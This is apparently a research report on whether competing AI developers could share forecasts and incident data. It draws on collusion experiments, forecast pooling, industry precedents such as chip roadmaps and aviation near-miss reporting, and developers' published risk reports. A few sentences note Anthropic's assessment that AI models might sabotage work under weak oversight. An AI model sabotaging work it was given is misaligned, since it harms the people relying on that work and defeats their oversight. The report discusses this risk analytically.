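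Cason and Mason's repeated markets are a better test. Sharing led sellers to cut output in some states of demand, which could look like collusion. To check, Cason and Mason ran other markets in which they forced sellers either to share or to conceal. Output was similar in both, and they concluded that sharing had not substantially increased tacit collusion (cooperation without an explicit agreement).

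The kind of information competitors share probably matters more than whether they share at all. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2021), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, ran an experiment in which firms that competed on quantity in several markets could exchange different kinds of information. After a single non-binding exchange about their plans, firms divided up the markets almost perfectly. Detailed records of each firm's recent conduct raised prices only slightly, even though firms could use them to identify and punish cheats.

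A capability forecast falls somewhere between the two. It can make a claim about technology ("Models will be able to do this work by 2028") or state a plan ("We will release a model that does this work in March"). An exchange among developers would be safer if it covered claims about technology and left out release dates, prices and planned capacity. Incident reports describe past events, so on this evidence they should carry less risk of collusion than forecasts.

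### How much accuracy pooling adds

In all these experiments the shared information was simple and true. Real forecasts are judgements, and developers may disagree about the same question. Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities and score those probabilities when the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

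Suppose five developers put the chance that AI will reach some capability by a certain date at 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and AI reaches it in time. Their scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.20. The average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the five forecasts, and it would be the same if AI had not reached the capability by then. Averaging the forecasts therefore always improves on the contributors' average score, unless they all made the same forecast.

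The average forecast doesn't always beat the best contributor's. The developer that said 90% did much better than the average, and if it expected to be the best forecaster, it would see little reason to join. Giving more weight to the better forecaster can help. Suppose two developers estimate a date with independent errors, and the error variance is 1 for the first developer and 4 for the second. A simple average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the first developer's estimate. Giving the first estimate 80% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8, so both developers gain.

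The Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, used weights of this kind, giving more influence to volunteers with good records. It also moved the pooled probability away from 50%, because each forecaster had only part of the available evidence. For example, if two people start from even odds and each moves to 70% on separate, independent evidence, someone with both pieces of evidence should say 84%. If both saw the same evidence, the pooled forecast should stay at 70%. Anyone pooling AI forecasts would therefore need to know what evidence each developer had used, which is often what developers most want to withhold.

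The project also put some volunteers in teams, and they did better than those who worked alone. Discussion lets people share evidence and correct each other's mistakes, though it can also make their errors more alike. Developers would probably find discussion the hardest part to copy, because explaining a forecast reveals far more than sharing only the number.

Tournament forecasters usually have no product to protect, and the scoring rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 60% does best, on average, by saying 60%. But the penalty for misstating a forecast is small. Saying 40% instead worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.04. A developer with a commercial reason to mislead its rivals could easily accept that penalty. The accuracy of pooled tournament forecasts is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a pool of competing developers could achieve with the same information.

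### Whether insiders forecast AI better

The value of developers' forecasts to outsiders depends on how much developers know that outsiders don't. Suppose outsiders' uncertainty about a date has a variance of 1. An independent signal from a developer with an error variance of 1 would cut this to 0.5, but one with an error variance of 9 would cut it only to 0.9.

So far, insiders' forecasts appear to have been somewhat more accurate than outsiders'. In Todd's scoring of past predictions, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but most experts and superforecasters were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts on AI, says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

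This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inside information, though. Someone who always expects fast progress will score well when progress is fast, with or without it. The experts may also include people who work for developers. A better test would put the same questions, on the same day, to staff who had seen unreleased models and to equally skilled forecasters who had not. It would need to include questions on which progress turned out to be slow, to distinguish knowledge from optimism.

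METR's finding that progress was faster inside Anthropic is more direct evidence that insiders have useful information. But knowing how fast progress has been may not make them better at predicting future progress. If developers published their old forecasts after releasing the models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, outsiders could compare the developers' accuracy with that of other forecasters. Rivals would learn less from these old forecasts than from current ones.

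## Industries that pool forecasts and incident data

Rivals in several industries have exchanged forecasts or accident reports for decades, with far more at stake than the students in the experiments had. American chipmakers wrote joint forecasts of their technology, carmakers announced how many cars they planned to build, and insurers estimate future claims from pooled records. Companies report cyber threats, and pilots report flying mistakes, to programmes run by the US government. Most of these exchanges have lasted, but the cyber programme lost about two-thirds of its participants in four years.

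### Semiconductors

A new generation of computer chips needs new materials and machines, which often come from outside suppliers and take years to develop. In June 1987, as American chip companies were forming a research consortium called SEMATECH, about 20 of their planners began holding workshops to agree on what the industry would need. *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' account by Spencer and Seidel, describes how these workshops grew into a national forecast.

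In 1991, a federal advisory committee brought nearly 100 people together to ask whether American firms could make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of existing forecasts. Many in the industry thought this was possible but doubted it was worth the cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, then took over the work. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led its technology committee.

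About 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days in November 1992 and produced a 15-year forecast of what chips would be like and what they would cost to make. Eleven working groups each covered a subject, such as lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. The groups had circulated drafts beforehand, and at the meeting they compared their needs and argued until most points were settled. Nearly 300 people helped update the forecast in 1994.

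| Year | Smallest feature on a chip, 1992 forecast (micrometres) | 1994 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2010 | – | 0.07 |

The association gave the roadmaps away worldwide, so a company could read them without contributing. Companies joined anyway because chipmakers can't use a new process until suppliers build the machines for it, and suppliers won't build them without expecting customers. Suppliers could learn from the roadmap what the whole industry would want and when. Companies that took part could also influence its contents.

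Intel had a lot of influence over the semiconductor roadmaps. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of the industry, and that by managing them they helped Intel dominate it until the mid-2010s. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) notes that the chairman of the international roadmap was for years also Intel's director of technology strategy.

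The international semiconductor roadmap replaced the American one in the late 1990s and ended in 2016. By then, only about four companies still made the most advanced logic chips. Each could plan directly with its suppliers, which probably made a joint forecast less useful. The engineering society IEEE runs the roadmap's successor, which covers a wider range of devices and systems.

### Did the roadmap speed the industry up?

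The 1994 roadmap was partly a target from the start. Its organisers assumed that Moore's law, which they took as a fourfold increase in complexity every three years, would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the organisers couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so they extended the trend and asked the working groups what it would take to keep up. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations then used the roadmap to plan their development and choose investments.

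Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits the engineers who worked to meet the expectation. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* instead explains the trend as a learning curve. On this view, costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, whether or not anyone has published a forecast. The cost of an electronic switch was already falling along a steady learning curve in the days of vacuum tubes, and solar cells and batteries show similar curves.

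The industry moved faster than the roadmap predicted. Intel was selling chips of the 0.18-micrometre generation in 1999 and the 0.13-micrometre generation in 2001, two and three years ahead of the 1994 forecast. The comparison is rough because the roadmap's dates were for the first memory chips of each generation, and Intel was making processors. Still, if the forecast had merely been self-fulfilling, the chips would have arrived on schedule. Chipmakers may have expected their rivals to meet the published dates and tried to beat them.

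The 1990s semiconductor roadmap very likely saved some time by getting suppliers ready together, but its overall effect on the speed of progress is uncertain because we can't observe how the decade would have gone without it. A joint forecast of AI capabilities could similarly help chip and power companies prepare. It could also give each developer a date to beat, which would be harmful if safety research could not keep up.

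### Carmakers' production plans

The chip roadmaps described the needs of the whole industry, but American carmakers each published their own plans. Starting before 1965, General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and the smaller American Motors told a trade journal, *Ward's Automotive Reports*, how many cars they planned to build each month, up to six months ahead. Ward's printed all the plans in the same issue and updated each month's figures until that month ended. Each company gave only a total, with no breakdown by model, and could change it freely.

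*Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compared nearly 7,000 of these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995. Plans announced at least 70 days before the end of the production month were 8.6% too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 29%. For plans announced in the last 25 days, the average error was 1.8%, with a standard deviation of 12.5%. Some overestimation is natural, because strikes, bad weather and missing parts cut production unexpectedly.

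Doyle and Snyder then asked whether rivals reacted to the plans. They predicted each company's next plan from its own and its rivals' last plans, allowing for the season and the time remaining. For later revisions, they also allowed for all the companies' earlier announcements. As in the market models, rivals should raise their own plans if a high plan signals strong demand for all cars, and cut them if it signals that one company has low costs.

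Rivals mostly moved in the same direction. When Ford's first plan was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its next plan by about 196 cars. Plans also affected actual production. An extra 1,000 cars in GM's plan a month ahead led Ford to build 86 more, and an extra 1,000 in Ford's plan led Chrysler to build 211 more. GM and Chrysler showed no clear response to each other.

Strikes help test whether production plans contained information about demand across the industry, because a strike lowers one company's output for reasons other than weak demand. If a strike cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more than it had first planned. A low production plan from Ford had the opposite effect on GM, which is good evidence that the plans did contain information about shared demand.

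An alternative explanation is that all the companies received the same news privately and some were quicker to put it in their plans. The slower companies would then seem to be learning from their rivals' announcements when they were only catching up. Doyle and Snyder think this unlikely because GM and Ford each responded to the other's announcements.

In the simplest market models, firms that choose quantities don't share information about common demand, but the carmakers shared it for at least three decades. Doyle and Snyder mention several conditions that could make sharing profitable, including rising costs, as in Kirby's model. A more ordinary reason is that parts suppliers and dealers were the main users of the schedules. A carmaker that didn't tell suppliers its plans might have run short of parts, so it had a reason to publish them even if its rivals gained.

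That reason also helps explain why the plans were credible without an auditor. A false plan would have misled the company's own suppliers, and overstating a plan would not have deterred rivals, because they would have built more cars in response.

Doyle and Snyder could not rule out collusion, since companies jointly restricting output might respond to each other's plans in the same way. Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues, in *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, looked for signs of collusion in 31 years of monthly production forecasts from this industry. Their model predicts that colluding firms will share more when demand is low and when they care more about the distant future. The companies forecast less often and less far ahead when they were more focused on short-term profit, which fits the model. But such companies may also put less effort into planning, so this evidence is indirect.

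Announcements about capacity may work differently from announcements about next month's output. Doyle and Snyder cite a study by Christensen and Caves (1997) of pulp and paper companies that announced expansions. In competitive markets, a company was more likely to abandon its project after a rival announced one, but in concentrated markets it was less likely to. Frontier AI is a concentrated market, so a developer that announces a huge data centre may make its rivals more determined to build theirs.

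### Insurers' forecasts of losses

Insurance is the closest match to pooled incident-risk forecasts. An insurer must set a price before it knows what the claims will cost, and its own records may contain too few fires or serious injuries for a reliable estimate. US insurers send records of premiums and claims to organisations such as the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which insurers set up in 1971 and which is now part of the data company Verisk.

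ISO's actuaries turn these records into a projected loss cost, the expected cost of claims for each unit of insurance in a future period. Suppose past claims on a certain type of house averaged $80 a year. If the actuaries expect late and unsettled claims to add 5% and rising repair costs to add 10% by the time the new policies apply, the projected loss cost is $80 × 1.05 × 1.10, or $92.40. An insurer that needs 30% of its premium for expenses and profit would charge $132, though a more efficient insurer could use the same forecast and charge less.

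Competitors who jointly forecast a major part of their costs could easily break competition law. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. The Act exempts the business of insurance to the extent that state law regulates it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

For years ISO also published complete advisory rates, which included expenses and profit. Critics said this encouraged insurers to charge the same prices, and around 1990 ISO switched to publishing loss costs alone. Insurers could still pool what they knew about risk, but each had to work out its own price.

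Congress has since protected pooled records more than pooled forecasts. The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020 removed most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers, but they can still compile past losses together and estimate how much those losses will grow as claims are settled. Other joint actuarial work, which could include projecting future costs, stays exempt only if it doesn't restrain trade.

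Insurers have strong reasons to pool data. State regulators generally require them to report their statistics, and small insurers would struggle to price some risks from their own records. Insurers also learn within a few years whether a forecast was right. But pooled records don't predict very rare disasters well. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 caused losses far beyond what many insurers had expected and bankrupted several of them. The industry then relied more on catastrophe models, which simulate storms that have not yet happened. An AI catastrophe would be harder to predict than a storm like Andrew, because meteorologists had a long record of smaller hurricanes to work from.

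### Cyber-threat indicators

Companies that share signs of a cyber attack mostly help others, so the free-rider models predict that they will share too little. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's free Automated Indicator Sharing service, created in 2016, was meant to make sharing easier. Government bodies and companies use it to exchange machine-readable threat indicators, such as internet addresses that attackers are using.

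The Homeland Security inspector general has tracked the service since its early years. These figures come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
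| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume of shared indicators depended heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. According to The Record, the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The company added more than 4 million indicators to each collection, but many were probably the same ones counted twice, so the total may exaggerate the recovery.

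Volume is also weak evidence of usefulness. DHS OIG (2020) had already advised the agency to improve quality by getting participants to share more. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback and heard from only ten, all of them private. The participants interviewed said the service was useful, but companies that found it useless may not have replied. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

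The inspector general blamed the decline on the agency's failure to recruit and keep participants. Legal risk doesn't explain it, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected participants throughout. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies that share under the Act are exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging cyber information with each other. The Act also exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests, preserves their trade secrets and legal privilege, and limits how federal agencies can use the information.

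The Act has become less dependable. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. After another brief lapse, Congress renewed it retroactively in February, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and has since extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations now want an extension to 2035, which the House has already passed as part of a defence bill. Senator Rand Paul has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

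The 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, as Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* notes. This is only weak evidence that companies don't need legal protection, because the lapse lasted about six weeks and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the Act. Their lawyers might give different advice if the protection ended permanently.

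Congress has decided to make some incident reporting mandatory. Under a rule due to take effect in early 2027, companies in critical sectors will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule should bring in reports of incidents that companies would rather hide, but it doesn't require forecasts.

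### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident after misreading the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender for details, and remove names before adding it to a public database. They can also send alerts about urgent hazards.

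To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension when a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, even if the agency learns of the violation from another source. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

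The system has received more than two million reports, with around 100,000 a year in recent years. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against treating these counts as incident rates. The system is most useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed, such as a confusing chart or two similar radio call signs.

Airlines pool more systematic data through a separate programme, ASIAS, which began in 2007. The nonprofit MITRE combines flight-recorder data and safety reports from many airlines, and each airline can compare its own record with the combined results. Fatal accidents on American airlines became much rarer over the decades when these programmes grew, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much reporting contributed.

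### Why some exchanges last

The precedents give mixed support to the idea that competitors will keep sharing information if a neutral body collects it, the law protects them, and only contributors benefit.

| Exchange | What participants share | Who collects it | Special legal protection | Benefit reserved for contributors | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip roadmaps | Forecasts for the whole industry | Industry bodies, with strong influence from Intel | Some, for joint research | No, apart from a say in the contents | 1992 to 2016, then a broader successor |
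| Car production plans | Each company's own plans | A trade journal | None | No | At least 1965 to 1995 |
| Insurance losses | Past claims, used for a forecast | Organisations that insurers set up | Antitrust exemption | Partly | Decades |
| Cyber indicators | Signs of attacks | A government agency | Strong | No | Since 2016, with a steep decline after 2020 |
| Aviation reports | Mistakes and near misses | NASA | Strong | Yes, the penalty waiver | Since 1976 |

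Neutrality seems to matter mainly when the collector could use the information against whoever supplied it. Pilots distrusted the FAA for this reason but accepted NASA as the collector. The chip roadmaps lasted more than two decades despite Intel's influence, because a chipmaker had little to fear from telling others what machines it would need in ten years.

The cyber programme lost most of its participants despite having the strongest legal protection of the five. Such protection may still be needed where sharing would otherwise be illegal or expose a company to penalties. Chipmakers needed less of it because a 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research, and because their forecasts left out prices and individual companies' output.

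Reserving the pooled results for contributors is less important in practice than in the models, since anyone could read the roadmaps and the carmakers' plans. In the exchanges that have lasted, each participant gains from its own contribution. A chipmaker gets suppliers to build what it needs, a carmaker gets parts on time, an insurer satisfies its regulator, and a pilot gets protection from a penalty. By contrast, a company that sends the government a cyber indicator mostly helps others, and it can receive their indicators without sending any.

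This explanation fits all five cases, but five cases are too few to prove it, and the comparison leaves out exchanges that never started. The cyber programme's decline had other causes, such as the agency's poor outreach.

### What AI development has and lacks

AI developers have some of the conditions that supported the chip roadmaps. They depend on chips, power stations and data centres that take years to build, so they gain if suppliers prepare for the right level of demand. However, a developer with a large budget can tell its suppliers in private what it expects to need, as the last few advanced chipmakers could. Suppliers need to know how much computing equipment to build. They have much less need to know when a developer's models might automate research or help with a cyber attack, so developers have the least reason to share with them the forecasts that matter most for safety.

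METR and government safety institutes are existing candidates for a neutral collector. METR has examined confidential forecasts at Anthropic, and the institutes test models before release. An institute that advises a regulator might be distrusted, as the FAA was, so a body without enforcement powers would be better placed to receive reports of near misses.

AI developers have patchier legal protection for sharing information than insurers or pilots do. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers threat indicators and defensive measures, so it could protect developers who warn each other about an attacker misusing their models, but it probably doesn't cover forecasts of what next year's model will be able to do. Developers have no equivalent of the insurers' antitrust exemption for such forecasts, and no general equivalent of the penalty waiver for pilots who report a near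 miss. Anonymity would also protect developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers.

AI developers also lack an agreed unit for their forecasts. Chipmakers could forecast in micrometres, carmakers in numbers of cars and insurers in dollars of claims, and everyone could later check the results. Two AI developers that both forecast "automated AI research by 2028" may mean different things, and pooling their dates would hide the disagreement. Before pooling forecasts, they would have to agree on what counts as automated research and who would judge whether a model had achieved it.

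## What developers publish about future capability and risk

Some AI developers publish long risk reports, safety policies, research targets and essays about where the technology is heading. Most of this material describes existing models. When developers look ahead, they usually state goals, or give forecasts with a date but no probability. Anthropic's documents are detailed enough for readers to check this almost line by line.

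### Risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a report every three to six months on whether its systems could contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), covers sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. Its summary table has six rows for each threat, and only the row headed "Looking forward" is about the future. That row has four entries, none with a date or a probability. Two begin with "We hope", and the other two list monitoring and safeguards that the company might continue, change or add.

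The overall ratings range from "very low" for automated R&D to "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) had announced reports that "quantify risk", but these ratings are in words rather than numbers. In August the company changed a February rating from "very low" to "low" in hindsight, according to thezvi. Correcting an old estimate openly is good practice. But the terms have no strict definition, as thezvi notes, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

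In its February report, Anthropic says it would consider serious harm from sabotage "highly plausible" if companies routinely let AI models do major technical work with very little oversight. The company doesn't estimate when that might happen, so the forecast is incomplete.

The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, as Axios reported. It also describes the most extreme version of automated research, in which AI systems speed up their own development so much that one year brings progress equivalent to a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power. Anthropic said it had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause harm. It could have published the range of its staff's estimates to show how much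 they disagreed.

Some of the August measurements would help outsiders make their own forecasts. Anthropic tested models on problems from its own work that had since been solved, leaving out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Model 2 found the underlying cause of 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But the trend is hard to extend, because the later Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, at 50.3% compared with 54.8%.

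These reports include some dated forecasts, not all of them about AI. thezvi mentions one from August, in which an interviewee expected a general-purpose chip that can stably convert biological information into digital information in three to five years. METR's review of the February report mentions a staff survey with a question about capability three months ahead. Three months gives a government little time to prepare, but people can soon check whether the forecast was right.

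### Decisions that depend on forecasts

The reports contain little about future models because Anthropic's rules don't call for much. Under the heading "Looking forward", the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, calls for plans to monitor and mitigate risks, but not for estimates of what the next model will do.

Anthropic still has to forecast capabilities to apply the policy. One of the policy's thresholds for dangerous automation is met if the company observes *or expects* AI capability gains at double the normal rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring two successive ninefold gains, or an 81-fold gain.

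Another commitment depends on forecasts of rivals' progress. Anthropic promises that if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. It admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. A credible forecast from a rival could settle that, so in this case sharing forecasts would help a developer slow down.

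The policy requires Anthropic to publish something about future capability in one situation. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from AI to be high, and defends going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must describe how its current and future models compare with its rivals' models.

Developers may also lack forecasts good enough to publish. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times as much effective compute could reach a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the danger was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions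 later.

Firm commitments can partly replace forecasts, because they let outsiders predict what a company will do even if nobody can predict how its models will behave. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them. Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections, but its future conduct is now harder to predict.

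### Forecasts with dates

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* contains three dated expectations about what AI will do. The first two extend a trend measured by METR, in which the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every four months. If that continued, in 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. The third was that Claude would write better code than the company's own engineers "within the year".

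The 2027 forecast doesn't depend much on the recent acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. Reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, requires 2.7 more doublings. That would take about 11 months at four months per doubling, which means early 2027, or about 19 months at the older rate of seven months, which means autumn 2027.

Checking whether the forecast was right may be harder. METR counts a task as within a model's ability if the model succeeds half the time, but a company delegating weeks of work would need a much higher success rate. METR also said that its estimate for Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. So someone would first have to build a test with tasks that take people weeks.

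Anthropic was vaguer about the most important event in the essay. The essay's timeline gives the date when AI systems build their own successors as "20XX?". It then describes three possible futures. Anthropic thought progress was unlikely to stall and that the world was probably heading for a future in which AI does much of the research while people still set its direction. It called fully autonomous self-improvement "plausible". A month earlier, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, had given both a date and a probability for fully automated research. He was speaking for himself, and his colleagues may have disagreed, but the essay included neither his forecast nor an alternative.

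Developers have been just as vague when speaking together. Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those who signed a public statement in 2026, which Clark reprinted in full. The signatories asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They said the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which might mean six months or five years away. Google DeepMind researchers were a little more specific in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that AI would match highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030.

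Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, based on ratings the company made with its own models. These two figures can support very different forecasts. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it will reach about 51% in February 2027. If instead the odds (the share that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by the same factor as before, the share will pass 90% by then. Anthropic can see the monthly figures, the planned models and the obstacles, so its own forecast would be much more informative than either calculation.

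### Goals

What a company aims to do may differ a lot from what it expects to do. Anthropic's safety roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. It doesn't treat them as firm commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly, and in April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had put the resources into broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. An outsider who had read the May deadline as a forecast would have been wrong by at least four and a half months.

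OpenAI has set dates for automating research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely, but said the public had an interest in knowing its goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work.

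OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. This doesn't disprove the claim, since human interns also need help, but a stricter evaluator might not have called the system an intern. Publishing the goal still gave outsiders a date to check.

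Pooling OpenAI's 2028 date with Clark's would be a mistake, because OpenAI's date is a goal and may not match what the company expects. If a company meets half of its goals on time, its goal dates are in effect its median estimates, but a company that sets very hard goals to motivate its staff may privately expect to finish a year late.

| Statement | Source | Kind | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
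| Catastrophic risk from automated R&D is very low | Anthropic, February 2026 | Current models | – | In words only |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic, September 2026 | Current models | August 2026 | – |
| AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | Anthropic, June 2026 | Forecast, if the trend holds | 2027 | None |
| AI could do all AI research on its own | Clark, May 2026 | Forecast | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
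| OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Goal | March 2028 | None |
| Anthropic will finish the first phase of its moonshot security research | Anthropic, May 2026 | Goal | 30 September 2026 | None |

Only Clark's prediction has both a date and a probability, and he made it as an individual. None of these statements gives the probability of a serious incident over a stated period.

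### What audits of transparency measure

Outside groups grade developers on their openness and safety practices, which could pressure them to publish forecasts. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

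Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
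| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score without inventing new practices. The gap is smallest for risk analysis, where even the best practices score poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing risks may not exist yet, whereas companies can borrow governance practices from other industries.

None of the four parts covers forecasting. The closest topic is risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, which Stelling and colleagues think it should state as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. A tolerance is a limit, not a forecast, but each is less useful without the other. If a company forecasts a 1% chance of a particular disaster but has never said what chance it would accept, nobody can tell whether the risk exceeds its limit.

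The audit graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. It mainly checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. It came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the top score is out of date.

Two other audits cover more topics. The 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers out of 100 on their disclosures about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded developers on 33 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. The best grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, received failing grades.

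Neither index has a category for forecasts, so a developer that published a well-calibrated estimate of next year's risks would probably gain little in any of the three rankings. An audit of forecasts could check whether each one has a date, a probability and a clear test, and how the developer's earlier forecasts turned out.

### What investors receive

Companies make much more precise forecasts when they need money. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029, about $80 billion above its earlier projection. The projected shortfalls were $17 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $45 billion in 2028. Readers could see how much the projection had changed and could later compare each figure with the result.

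A company that plans to spend this much must expect its future models to be capable of work that customers will pay for. But outsiders can't tell from the spending which capabilities it expects. The same $45 billion could reflect a confident forecast of automated research, or an ordinary forecast of more people using chatbots.

Investors can also sue a company that knowingly misleads them with a forecast. A 1995 US law shields listed companies from some of these lawsuits if they attach meaningful warnings to their forecasts, but it doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Members of the public who rely on an essay about AI in 2027 have no similar remedy. This difference may partly explain why financial projections include numbers and most public forecasts don't, although money is also much easier to measure than capability.

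### Forecasts as promotion

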